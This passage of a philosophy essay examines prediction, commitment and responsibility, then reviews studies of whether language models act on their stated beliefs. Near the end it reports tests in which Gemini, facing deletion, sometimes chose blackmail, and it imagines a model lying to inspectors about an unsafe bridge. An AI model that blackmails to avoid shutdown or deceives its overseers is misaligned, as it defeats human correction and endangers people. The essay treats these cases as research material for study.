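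So Spohn and Levi were wrong if they meant that a person can't predict a choice while making it, but they were right that she can't make the choice just by predicting it, and Hieronymi agrees. The adoption case supports claim (d) better than the crowding-out thesis did, because the woman's prediction is very strong and she is still not committed.

### Planning around one's own failings

Professor Procrastinate, a stock character in this debate, has an invitation to write a review. He ought to accept it and write the review on time, but he knows that if he accepts he will probably never write it. Suppose that a punctual review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, since the editor can ask someone else, and accepting without delivering is worth 0. If his credence that he would write it is 0.2, then

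$$EU(\text{accept}) = 0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 0 = 2, \qquad EU(\text{decline}) = 6$$

and he should decline. Spohn and Levi's arguments don't stand in his way, because he is choosing whether to accept and predicting what he will do later.

In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Marušić says that people evade a decision when something is up to them and they settle whether they will do it by looking at the evidence, instead of the reasons for and against doing it. He would accuse Procrastinate of this, because Procrastinate predicts his own future conduct as if it were not up to him.

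The charge is part of Marušić's defence of promising against the evidence. A groom who promises lifelong fidelity may know that many people like him have broken that promise. Marušić answers, as he does for the smoker, that the groom may believe he will succeed, because of his reasons for being faithful, and so can promise sincerely. That is plausible for the groom, but the person who receives a promise also has an interest in the evidence. If a man who has never repaid a loan promises to repay £500, his good reasons for repaying may convince him that he will, but he still owes the lender a warning about his record.

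White replies to the charge of evasion with a different example. A woman would like to ring her mother on Mother's Day but expects that she would say something cruel, so she sends an email. She treats her conduct on the phone as something she can't settle *now*, because she would abandon any resolution she made. She doesn't deny that she would be choosing her words, or that she would be to blame for them. White considers her unreliability a flaw, but one she has to deal with.

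Someone who predicts that he will fail can also still consider the reasons to try. In another of White's cases, a criminal called Green stands outside a police station. He expects that if he goes in to confess, he will lose his nerve and leave without saying a word. He may still have to go in, because confessing matters so much that even a small chance of it is worth taking.

White does think some people misuse predictions about themselves. A friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to let it out eventually, so he tells it tonight, when it will make him popular. Suppose keeping the secret for good is worth 10, letting it out later is worth 0, and telling it tonight is worth 1. If the chance that he would keep it is 0.05, staying quiet tonight has an expected utility of 0.5, so he should tell. The calculation has the same form as Procrastinate's,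 and it doesn't explain why Procrastinate seems responsible and Pierre doesn't.

White's explanation is that Pierre profits from his own disloyalty. His wish to be popular was never a good enough reason to betray his friend, and expecting to betray her later doesn't make it one. Wanting to cheer someone up would not justify telling the secret either, since a loyal friend would have given up that benefit too. But Pierre might tell someone harmless now because he would otherwise blurt the secret out when it could ruin his friend's reputation. White thinks this could be justified, since protecting her reputation is also a reason for keeping quiet.

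Hieronymi agrees about both versions of Pierre but puts the point differently. In her view, someone choosing a second-best plan should still be guided by the reasons they would want to act on if they could rely on themselves. This standard also distinguishes good refusals from bad ones. If Procrastinate declines so that the editor can find a more reliable reviewer, he is acting on the same concern that made the review worth writing. If he has been looking for an excuse to spend the month at the beach, he is more like the popular Pierre.

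On Hieronymi's reading, neither Pierre is in what Sartre called bad faith, because neither denies that the decision is his. Her account better fits a man White describes, who has come into some money. When a friend asks what he will do with it, he says that he will probably gamble it away at the track, and that anyone who knows him would say the same. If he means that this settles the matter, he is deceiving himself, because the money will stay in his account until he decides to bet it. Sartre's gambler, who has resolved to quit, makes the opposite mistake if he relies on the resolution to stop him.

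The best response is usually to find a plan that makes the prediction false. A father who knows he will give in when his child cries at bedtime can leave the house and let his partner handle it, and Procrastinate could accept the review and bet a colleague £200 that he will finish it. Hieronymi thinks such plans still involve a defect, since the father is managing himself as he would manage someone he couldn't trust. But making one doesn't evade responsibility. If Procrastinate accepts without such a plan, and then puts off the review as he foresaw, he shows ordinary weakness of will. Although his forecast was correct, he can't give it to an editor as his reason for not having written the review.

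## Whether responsibility needs commitment

A colleague who foresaw that the review would never arrive owes the editor no explanation, because unlike Procrastinate he never agreed to write it. Contrasts like this lend appeal to claim (c), that nobody is responsible for anything except through a commitment. But the claim is more plausible for some meanings of "responsible" than for others.

### Love, visits and a false alibi

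In 1996 the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability. Conduct is *attributable* to someone if it comes from her own values and so shows what sort of person she is. She is *accountable* for it if she is properly open to blame and sanction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Watson thought accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. A man who grew up amid violence may really be cruel, but if his upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for others, it may be unfair to blame him as much as anyone else.

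David Shoemaker added answerability as a third kind of responsibility in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), and a longer version of one of his examples separates all three. A mother can't stop loving her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker thinks her love reveals a great deal about her but rests on no reasons, so asking her to justify it would be pointless. The love is attributable to her, but she is not answerable for it.

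Suppose a woman visits a man in prison because nobody else will. Friends can ask why she goes, and she can tell them, so she is answerable for the visits. But she wrongs nobody by going, so nobody has grounds to blame her. If she had given the police a false alibi for him, she would be open to blame as well as answerable, and the families of his later victims could rightly resent her.

Angela Smith (2012), replying to Shoemaker, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She suspects that the mother has reasons for her love. A woman who had given her son up at birth and never met him would presumably not feel it, so the love seems to respond to the years they shared. Smith also thinks Shoemaker's test for attributability is too broad. Obsessive-compulsive disorder explains a lot about how someone behaves towards others, but people don't call a woman a coward for staying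 at home once they learn that she is terrified of contamination.

Smith treats accountability as answerability for breaking an obligation. Shoemaker describes a husband, George, who gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, although she dislikes them and keeps dropping hints. Martha is only disappointed, but she would be furious if she found out he was having affairs. Shoemaker takes her two reactions to show two kinds of responsibility. Smith answers that if Martha lost her temper about the carnations, nothing about George would have changed, so the kind of responsibility he bears can't have changed either. This is a good objection to using Martha's reaction as the test. It doesn't remove Watson's worry about fairness, because a violent upbringing is a fact about the person others blame, not about how they react to him.

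The mother never settled on loving her son, so if she is responsible for her love in any sense, claim (c) is false for that sense of responsibility. The serious case for (c) is about answerability and accountability.

### Answering for an act and answering for a forecast

The case can be put as a short argument:

1. People answer for an act only if they settled on doing it, for whatever reasons they had.
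2. Someone who only predicts an act has settled what will happen, not what to do.
3. So nobody answers for an act just because she predicted it.

The first premise extends to action Hieronymi's idea that people answer for what they have settled. In the earlier example, a therapist was sure that a woman would adopt a child. Once the woman has decided, her friends can ask her why she is adopting, but they can ask the therapist only why she expected it.

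Prediction can extend responsibility from an act or omission to its consequences, although it can't create responsibility where there was no act or omission. Suppose a man predicts that his drunk friend will drive home, and leaves the car keys on the table anyway. He is responsible for leaving the keys, though not for the driving, and his prediction makes leaving them worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a principle from Carolina Sartorio that applies here, which holds that someone responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, if she meets the relevant conditions on knowledge. Usually this means that she foresaw the result, or could and should have foreseen it.

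People also answer for their predictions. If a coach tells a player that she is going to lose, she can ask why he thinks so, and he is open to criticism if he has no evidence. He has a normative commitment, though not a commitment to making her lose. A weather station also makes forecasts, but nobody can ask it to defend them. So prediction alone doesn't make the coach answerable, and his case doesn't refute claim (d), that prediction alone supplies no commitment.

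Answering for a forecast is different from being to blame when it turns out false. KQED considers a couple who sue a meteorologist because hail ruined their wedding, and concludes that they would and should lose. The meteorologist has to answer for how she reached her forecast, but the hail is not her fault if she read her data carefully.

Responsibility also involves more than blame. In *Two Faces of Responsibility for Beliefs*, Luvisotto (2023) complains that philosophers usually model responsibility for belief on accountability for action and neglect attributability. If the coach always expects his female players to crack under pressure, whatever their records, his forecasts show something about him, whether or not anyone is in a position to punish him for them.

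### Negligence and forgetting

The argument's first premise looks too strong, because people blame each other for things nobody decided to do. *Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish* (2011) presents negligence as a puzzle because a negligent person has not chosen to cause harm, or even to risk it.

Some cases easily fit the view that responsibility needs commitment. Clarke's *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission* begins with a workman on a roof who throws building materials into a busy street without looking. He settled on throwing them, so he can answer for the throw and for the injuries he should have foreseen. Forgetting is harder to fit, because there may be no act at all. In another of Clarke's examples, described in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Omissions*, he promises his wife he will buy milk on the way home, but gets distracted and drives past the shop.

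A defender of the premise can say that the man with no milk broke an earlier commitment. He had decided to buy it, and his wife is complaining that he didn't. But *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* mentions a case with no such plan, in which someone leaves a dog in a hot car. The owner may never have resolved to remember the dog. She may not even have made a careless choice earlier, such as taking a phone call while she parked.

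The defender can then appeal to a standing commitment. When the owner took on the dog, she accepted a standard of care that binds her even when she isn't thinking about it. Murray and Vargas, in *Vigilance and Control*, describe many such lapses as failures of vigilance. People have to manage what they know so that it comes to mind when it matters, and they are at fault if they could have but didn't. This explains why the owner is to blame and a passenger with dementia is not.

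On Smith's account, people can be responsible without having made an earlier commitment. In her view, what people notice and forget generally reflects what they judge important, even if they have never put it into words. George misses Martha's hints because her tastes don't matter much to him, even though he never decided to ignore them. She minds that her tastes matter so little to him. This explains better than a broken commitment why it can hurt so much when someone forgets.

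It works less well for a single lapse. Suppose the dog's owner is devoted to it and has never left it before, and the hospital has just rung about her father. Forgetting the dog that morning is poor evidence of what she cares about. Smith says only that *many* unintentional omissions reflect people's judgements, so Smith could deny that the owner is responsible for this one. The owner would hardly agree, because she would feel that she had failed the dog. The idea of a standing commitment makes sense of that feeling, since people can fall short of a commitment however much they care.

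A further question is whether others should think worse of the owner. Greenberg, in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, objects that neither Joseph Raz's nor H. L. A. Hart's theory of negligence explains why negligence reflects badly on the negligent person. The appeal to a standing commitment doesn't explain this either, but that may not be a flaw in this case, because the owner's children could expect her to apologize without concluding that she is callous.

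These cases suggest a more careful version of (c), that people are responsible for what they have settled on and what they have taken charge of. This covers the milk, the dog and the babysitter with the running bath, but not every case. A man who lets a heavy door swing back into a stranger's face owes her an apology, though he never took charge of her and may not have known she was there. Everyone owes strangers that much care, whether or not they have agreed to it. If this duty also counts as a commitment, (c) becomes a truism again.

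The conclusion about prediction doesn't depend on fixing the premise, because none of these people became responsible by making a prediction. Several are at fault for failing to make one.

### The L'Aquila trial

Scientists feared that an Italian court had gone further and punished people for making a wrong prediction. In spring 2009 a series of small tremors shook the city of L'Aquila, and a government commission on major risks met to discuss them. Days later, on 6 April, an earthquake killed 309 people and displaced 65,000 more, as ANSA's *Earthquake scientists acquitted in L'Aquila ruling* (2014) reports. In October 2012, after a 13-month trial, Judge Marco Billi found seven people who had taken part in the meeting guilty of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had asked for.

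Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case* (2015) describes the accusation against the experts as a failure to warn residents adequately of the danger. They were not accused of failing to predict when the earthquake would strike. Seismologists can't do that, so a conviction for it would have been absurd. AFP's *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (2014) reports that the prosecution persuaded the judge, Billi, that the experts had offered "disastrous reassurance" when they should have made clear that the risk was real. According to Physics World, Billi's 943 pages of reasons included criticism of their "conscious and uncritical" part in a "media operation" ordered by Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Civil Protection Department. Billi also held that they had assessed the risk superficially.

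In November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists. They upheld the conviction of the seventh defendant, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who had been Bertolaso's deputy, but cut his sentence to two years. A year later Italy's highest court of appeal upheld both decisions. The case against De Bernardinis concerned his public comments that there was "no danger" because the small shocks were relieving the pressure underground. Relatives of the dead believed that such reassurances had persuaded many people to stay in their homes, according to DW's *Italian court clears experts in quake trial*.

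A failed forecast, a poor assessment of the risk and a false reassurance are different faults, and the final verdicts fit false reassurance best. If the appeal judges had thought the commission's assessment was itself a crime, they would presumably not have acquitted all six scientists. But the acquittals don't prove that the assessment was good. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the defence also argued that nobody had proved a clear causal link, and an assessment can be careless without causing a death.

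A reassurance affects other people's decisions differently from a forecast. Suppose a resident would sleep in her car on any night when the chance of a serious earthquake was above 1 in 1,000. If an expert told her it was 1 in 500, she would go to the car, although there would almost certainly be no earthquake. If an official told her there was no danger, she would go to bed. The expert leaves her to judge whether the risk justifies a night in the car, while the official has in effect told her what to do. The official is therefore responsible for choosing to reassure her as well as for what he believed.

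David Wolman, a writer quoted by AFP, observed that scientists who hear "improbable" know that rare events do occur, whereas most people take it to mean that the event won't happen. A careful forecast can therefore reassure people by accident, so forecasters have reason to consider how they will be understood, but it would be harsh to hold them accountable for every misunderstanding. According to KQED, even De Bernardinis's conviction sets a troubling precedent. That worry would be fair if he had given an honest estimate that turned out badly, but "no danger" would have been a poor description of the risk even if no earthquake had followed.

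### Whether believers have to be agents

De Bernardinis chose what to say, but people don't usually choose what to expect, so something else has to explain why they are responsible for their expectations. Philosophers such as Moran and Matthew Boyle appeal to a kind of agency. They think a person who believes something directly on the basis of her reasons is the author of her belief, and has a special responsibility for it that she would not have for a belief she had to manipulate herself into holding.

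In *Rational Agency and the Struggle to Believe What Your Reasons Dictate*, Gertler calls this view agentialism and tests it on the case of Diane. Arguments against free will have convinced Diane that nobody deserves blame. But when she sees an oil executive leaving his SUV, she scratches it with her keys and thinks he deserved it. She wants her attitude to match her arguments, so she takes up mindfulness meditation, having good evidence that it will weaken such feelings. After long practice, she no longer blames anybody.

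Agentialists would say that Diane has merely controlled her belief. Gertler answers that Diane is just as responsible for it as she would be if the arguments had changed her mind completely on the first day. The main theories of responsibility base it on whether a person was guided by her own values, whether she can recognise and respond to reasons, or whether it is appropriate for others to react to what she did. Diane is responsible by all three standards. She meditated because she wanted to believe what her evidence supported, she could respond to a new argument for free will, and her effort deserves some admiration.

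Moran thinks that this sort of control isn't truly first-personal. One reason to agree is that Diane could use it on someone else. If she brainwashed a friend into rejecting free will, she would be responsible for his belief, but the belief wouldn't be hers. Gertler replies that Diane's own belief is hers because her evidence supports it and explains why she worked to acquire it, whereas the friend's evidence does neither.

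Gertler concedes that Diane could not have known which belief to aim for unless some of her judgements had responded directly to reasons. This helps the agentialist, who can say that Diane settled the question when she accepted the arguments, and that the meditation only brought the rest of her thinking into line with that judgement. If she later forgot the arguments and kept the belief only through daily practice, she would be responsible for it as something she maintains, much as a gardener is responsible for a hedge. Gertler is right that people can be responsible for beliefs they reach indirectly, but to be responsible for hers as a believer, Diane seems to need reasons she still accepts.

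Campbell and Greenberg (2023), in *Mental agency and rational subjectivity*, doubt that agency explains responsibility for belief. Being the agent of something doesn't make a person responsible for it. A host who stirs sugar into her guests' tea without knowing that someone has laced it with arsenic poisons them, but she isn't responsible for poisoning them. So agentialists have to say what kind of agency believing involves, and Campbell and Greenberg think each answer has problems.

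People do not generally choose their beliefs as they choose their actions. William Alston pointed out that even half a billion dollars would not enable someone to believe that the United States is still a British colony. Carl Ginet offered a more promising case of choice, in which a traveller fifty miles from home decides to believe that she locked the front door so that she can enjoy herself. But even if she does choose her belief, most beliefs are not like hers. People are also responsible for failing to believe what is obvious, and they don't usually choose that failure.

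If believing is active because it responds to reasons, then agency seems redundant, since the capacity to respond to reasons would itself explain why people are responsible for their beliefs. Conor McHugh has tried to show that agency and responsiveness to reasons can't be separated, since passive states such as headaches are never responses to reasons. Campbell and Greenberg answer with the example of someone who is sad because a favourite uncle has moved abroad. He has a reason for his sadness, but being sad isn't obviously something he does. They claim to have raised a problem that defenders of agentialism have not clearly solved, but not to have refuted every form of the view.

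If they are right, a forecaster can answer for her forecast without having chosen it or made any practical commitment. A weather station responds to evidence only in the thin sense that its output changes with the air pressure. The forecaster must also be able to see that a reading was a poor reason for her forecast, and withdraw the forecast because of that. Someone could call this ability a kind of agency, but the ability would still explain why she can answer for her forecast.

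### Blaming someone on the statistics

Lara Buchak's example of a stolen phone concerns the commitment of the person who blames, rather than the person blamed. Someone leaves her phone in a room with a man and a woman she hardly knows, and returns to find that one of them has taken it. Suppose men commit 98 per cent of such thefts. Without other evidence, her credence that the man took it should be about 0.98, but she would not be justified in blaming him.

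Now suppose that she has no statistics, but a passer-by says he saw the man take the phone. If this witness would pick the right person nine times out of ten, her credence should be only 0.9. But she could now reasonably believe that the man took it, and blame him. So a high credence is not enough to justify blame, and blame can be reasonable at a somewhat lower credence.

Unfairness to men can't fully explain what is wrong with relying on the statistic. Suppose 98 of the 100 guests at a wedding each stole a spoon. The hotel manager should be 98 per cent confident that any particular guest was a thief, but she still couldn't pick one at random and blame him. To blame someone, it seems she has to fully believe that he did it, taking it as a fact, and be ready to defend that belief to him.

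This requirement applies to the person who blames. If the man did take the phone, he was responsible for the theft all along, even while its owner had only statistics as evidence. The example therefore supports the claim that *holding* someone responsible takes a commitment that prediction doesn't supply, but not (c), which is about what makes the thief responsible. The statistic is good enough for an insurer setting premiums or an owner deciding whom to watch next time, but not for telling the man that he is a thief.

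## Whether language models act on the beliefs they report

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a better test case than the pure predictors considered so far, which were weather stations and imaginary creatures, because language models start out as predictors and then have to make choices. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text to assign probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They then train it further, often using people's ratings of its answers, and connect it to tools such as search engines. The finished model can give a probability that a patient is ill and also recommend whether to test her, so researchers can check whether the recommendation is consistent with the probability.

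### Two accounts of a model's beliefs

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns only to predict text, doesn't produce beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but the model's internal states at this stage are defective if they make its predictions worse, and a false but simple picture of the world might improve the predictions. If people then reward the model for true answers, truth may become the standard for its internal states, which would make them beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty that people reward the answers they *think* are true.

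They measure a model's credence by asking it whether a proposition $p$ is the case:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Here $as(p)$ is the total probability the model gives to replies that agree, such as "yes" and "sure", and $ds(p)$ is the total for replies that disagree. Suppose someone asks whether it will rain, and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to agreeing, 0.2 to disagreeing and 0.2 to saying that it can't discuss the weather. Its credence in rain is $0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75$.

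On this definition, a model can have a credence in rain without ever deciding whether to carry an umbrella. But the definition can't represent lying. Suppose a model has learned that a bridge is unsafe, but has also learned to tell inspectors that it is safe. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 when they ask whether the bridge is safe, the formula assigns it a credence of 0.99 that the bridge is safe. Hofweber and colleagues concede that their account won't work for models that can lie. To lie is to say something one doesn't believe, and the formula determines what a model believes only from what it would say.

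*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder 2026) quotes a different account, by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025). On that account, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This is close to Lewis's idea of an interpreter who looks for the beliefs that make sense of what someone does. The account can explain the bridge example. If the model also planned delivery routes and sent every van the long way round, the best hypothesis would be that it believed the bridge was unsafe and wanted to mislead the inspectors.

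A model that lied more thoroughly, and also sent the vans over the bridge, would be a problem for this account too. So is the case of Nora and Ines, whose different credences were consistent with all the same choices.

### Betting against a stated forecast

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model to forecast questions that had opened on Metaculus, a forecasting site, after the models' training data ended. They then told the model the site's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs.

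Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and the market gives it 0.4. A bet of $100 on the event would return $250 if it happened, so by the model's own forecast the average return is $0.6 \times 250 = \$150$. A bet of $100 against the event would return about $67 on average, so the model should bet on the event.

In tests by Pal and colleagues, no model bet in line with its own forecast more than 79 per cent of the time, however they measured its confidence. The GPT models were among those that bet against their own forecasts more often than not. The models understood the task well enough, since six of the seven always chose the right side when betting on a fair coin.

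If the models sensibly revised their forecasts towards the market's after seeing it, that would explain cautious bets but not bets in the opposite direction. A credence that moves from 0.6 towards a market forecast of 0.4 still favours the same side until it reaches 0.4.

In a second experiment, Pal and colleagues asked models trivia questions and told them they could use a search tool, described as reliably correct, only when they were unsure of the answer. Models generally searched more often when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate, and for Mistral's stated confidence it was close to zero.

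Better-calibrated models were not much more likely to act on their forecasts. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, events it gives a probability of 0.7 happen about 70 per cent of the time. The correlation between calibration and acting consistently with forecasts averaged only 0.17 across all the experiments. This figure is rough because it comes from only seven models, but it fits the part of claim (d) about prediction alone not supplying a bearing on action.

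*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap in tests where models may decline to answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining earns nothing, a model should answer only if its credence in the answer is above 0.9. The models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty for errors rose, which is correct because the penalty is not evidence about the answer. But they mostly failed to decline when they should have. MacFarlane's Sam was equally confident of crossing the plank over the ditch and over the chasm but crossed only the ditch, whereas these models were more like someone who crosses both.

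### One number behind sixteen answers

Pal and colleagues told the models what to maximise. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests that don't require knowing a model's utilities, as long as those utilities depend only on the model's decision and whether the patient is actually ill.

The first test requires the stated probability to contain all the information about the illness that the model uses in deciding. Suppose a model gives forty patients the same probability of heart disease, 0.3, but diagnoses only ten of them. If the disease is more common among those ten than among the other thirty, the model used information that its stated probability left out. The second test requires the model's choices to shift, as the stated probability rises, towards those that make more sense for an ill patient.

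Yamin and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout. The models had to diagnose heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children, or defer. They gave their probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so neither could influence the other.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, though often not by much. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15 per cent on average for Llama and by 5 or 6 per cent for the others. Nine combinations clearly passed the second test, and only Llama's choices on the fever task clearly moved in the wrong direction. The other six combinations were consistent with choices that never moved the wrong way but sometimes did not move at all.

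Passing both tests would not prove that a model held the credence it stated. A model that always stated half its credence would do just as well, because halving leaves the patients in the same groups and order. Yamin and colleagues also point out that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

The models' probabilities were also incoherent in another way. The probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities of illness given each possible result of a further observation, weighted by how likely each result is. The models often broke this rule by a wide margin, and those that did well on the decision tests did not always do well on this one.

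Smolin and Wilder looked for the belief behind a model's answers instead of assuming that any one answer stated it. They used 500 cases of each of three kinds:

- whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease;
- whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf;
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

For each case, they asked a model for three probability judgements and thirteen decisions. Some of the decisions posed the same problem in different words. For example, they might tell the model to act if the probability was above one third, or offer it a bet that gained 2 points or lost 1. Someone maximising expected points should treat the two alike, because $2p > 1 - p$ exactly when $p$ is above one third.

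They then tried to explain all sixteen answers with a single number between 0 and 1 for each case. For capable models, the number inferred from a model's probability judgements predicted its decisions well, and its decisions could also be used to predict its probability judgements. Given two cases, the predictions usually put them in the right order between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. A stated probability was much less predictive for weak models, which also tended to require a higher probability before acting if the decision was framed as a bet.

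Smolin and Wilder's result is much more favorable to stated beliefs than Pal and colleagues' result, partly because some of the models were newer and more capable. Smolin and Wilder also used a more lenient measure. Suppose a model acts only when its credence is above 0.5, although its instructions say one third. Smolin and Wilder's method can learn the threshold the model uses and predict its decisions, whereas Pal and colleagues would count many of those decisions as inconsistent. But the most capable models also came close to following the instructed thresholds, so the more lenient measure does not fully explain the better result.

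It is less clear whether a reported probability describes a belief the model holds across conversations or one it formed in a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. This is natural if a model forms a view as it reasons, but it means two conversations with the same model can involve different beliefs about the same patient.

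Claim (a) holds that nothing is a belief unless it bears on action, and the results show how far models meet that condition. In capable models, a number that predicts what they say also predicts what they choose. Only a belief with no effect on any choice would refute (a), and even the models that bet badly don't clearly provide one. Mistral's stated confidence hardly affected its use of the search tool, but it might have affected something else. A defender of (a) could also deny that this confidence was a belief.

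The results also don't show that a model with coherent answers believes anything. Someone could connect a weather station to a flag, a siren and a greenhouse window, and a single reading would then predict what all three do, even though the station believes nothing. The models can handle far more varied problems, so it is more useful to suppose that they have beliefs, but Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny it.

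### Asking a model for its reasons

Claim (b), that something is a belief only if its holder must answer for it, concerns reasons more than probabilities. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, take up Schwitzgebel's idea that belief consists of outward patterns, and ask whether the reasons models give match the pattern of their choices. They tested four model families, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning.

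Freedman and Toni had language models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. One drug might be more effective and the other safer. From several hundred such choices, they estimated how much weight each model gave to each attribute. They used the weights to predict each model's choices on new problems and to identify the attribute that most favoured the predicted option.

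The estimates predicted the models' choices correctly 80.4 per cent of the time. But when models named the attribute that mattered most to them, it matched the one Freedman and Toni had identified only 61 per cent of the time. The models almost never picked an irrelevant attribute, such as the thickness of a label's border, so they weren't naming attributes at random. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the estimates.

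Pal and colleagues tested something closer to an argument by letting a model answer a question and then telling it that its answer was incorrect. Models were generally moderately more willing to give way when they had been less confident. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini followed this pattern most consistently, while the Gemini models followed it no better than the small open models. But contradicting a model without giving a reason is a poor test of answerability. Ruth withdrew her claim about the blue jar because she remembered using the key at noon, and she would not have needed to withdraw it if Theo had just said she was wrong.

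A better experiment could give the model a good reason to reconsider and check whether it withdrew only the claims that the reason counted against. Even perfect results would not settle (b), because they would show that the model responds to "why?" as an answerable believer would, but not that anyone is entitled to demand an answer from it. The experiment also couldn't show that a system without this ability has no beliefs. The infant looking for her toy would fail every such test, and the dispute is about whether she believes the toy is under the cloth.

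### Measuring when a model commits

Several researchers use "commitment" to mean something measurable in a model. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid, where it had to collect a key and unlock a door. They interrupted its written reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction. They call the earliest point after which the preferred direction no longer changes "action commitment". It typically came about halfway through the reasoning.

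They also asked the model about the grid at points along the way. Its preferred direction changed 682 times in the reasoning they examined, and only 14 of those changes (2.1 per cent) coincided with at least one of six reports about the grid's current state becoming correct or incorrect. So the model rarely changed direction because it had corrected a mistake in its reports. Its reports were about 83 per cent accurate both before and after it settled on a direction.

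The model's beliefs may still have affected its choices. A woman planning a walk may change her route three times without changing her mind about where she is, because she is working out which way is shorter. The count also leaves out changes in confidence. The model's reported uncertainty fell slightly around the point of commitment, and its reports helped somewhat to predict when it was about to switch from a good direction to a bad one.

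In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway. Bain would have said the model didn't believe the wall was there. These three cases are only illustrations, and all come from one model in one simple grid.

Okcu and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its moves. After the model had reasoned, its moves fitted these estimates better, although its estimated beliefs about its location had become less accurate. The size of this improvement is uncertain because the estimated preferences predicted only 45 per cent of the model's moves in new situations.

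Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define commitment for answers. They asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before giving its verdict. At each token they computed

$$\delta = \ln P(\text{yes}) - \ln P(\text{no})$$

from the probabilities the model gave to the possible verdicts. The model counts as committed from the first point at which the eventual answer leads by at least 2, and stays in the lead until the verdict appears. A lead of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 for that answer. On average the model reached this point 17 to 31 tokens before its verdict, depending on the version of the task.

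This is not practical commitment, because a state can be stable without the model holding to it. Showing practical commitment would require giving the model both good and bad reasons to change its mind. Okcu and colleagues came closer to this by adding a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct. The model nearly always switched, unless it was already almost certain. That looks like weak commitment, although a person who found such a sentence in her own notes might reasonably trust it too.

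Commitment in Zhang and colleagues' sense isn't normative commitment either, because their definition sets no standard that the model could fall short of. In one version of their task, the model committed to a wrong answer eight times, and their measure treats these cases just like the others. They say that they are not measuring belief in general. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) uses "commitment" in another experiment, where models can abstain from answering, so the three experiments may not measure the same thing.

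### Predicting a character

Some people think language models never stopped being mere predictors. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an essay written with Richard Ngo as mentor, argues that a model infers the situation that best explains the text it has read, then continues the text to fit that situation. In a popular version of this idea, a chatbot's answers are predictions of what a character, such as a helpful assistant, would say.

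The essay's main example is a set of tests in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could behave unethically. Gemini often recognised that the situation was artificial, and sometimes acted unethically anyway. In one test, an AI that was about to be deleted had found material it could use for blackmail, and Gemini remarked that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". It behaved better when it took the scenario for a trap than when it took it for a puzzle. The essay argues that if a system had a stable preference about blackmail, its behaviour would depend less on what kind of story it seemed to be in.

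That is suggestive, but people also behave differently in games. A woman who lies while playing Werewolf may be honest everywhere else, and her behaviour depends on whether she believes she is playing.

The essay defines actions as self-fulfilling beliefs, so it has the same problem as Velleman's account of intention with the insomniac, whose belief that he will stay awake keeps him awake. The essay also requires the belief to take effect through whatever controls the system's behaviour. This would probably exclude the insomniac, but it again relies on a distinction between what a system does and what happens to it.

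The experiments on belief and choice can't rule out this reading. A good prediction of how a competent doctor would talk and act will include probabilities that fit her decisions, so we would expect Smolin and Wilder's results either way. Mismatches between reported probabilities and decisions are no easier to interpret, because a model might be predicting an inconsistent character or predicting a consistent one badly.

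If a language model is predicting what a character would say, its beliefs may be about the character rather than about what the character describes. An actor playing a doctor may say "her kidneys are failing" because the doctor would say it, without believing anything about anyone's kidneys. Hofweber and colleagues would answer that training for truth can give a model beliefs about the patient too. One way to look for such beliefs would be to have a model play a consistently overconfident doctor, then ask it, out of character, how likely the patient is to be ill. If its out-of-character answers were reliably more accurate, the model would have information about the patient that it was not simply attributing to the doctor. A critic could still say that the model had switched to predicting a different character who answers honestly.

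## Designing systems that commit and systems that only predict

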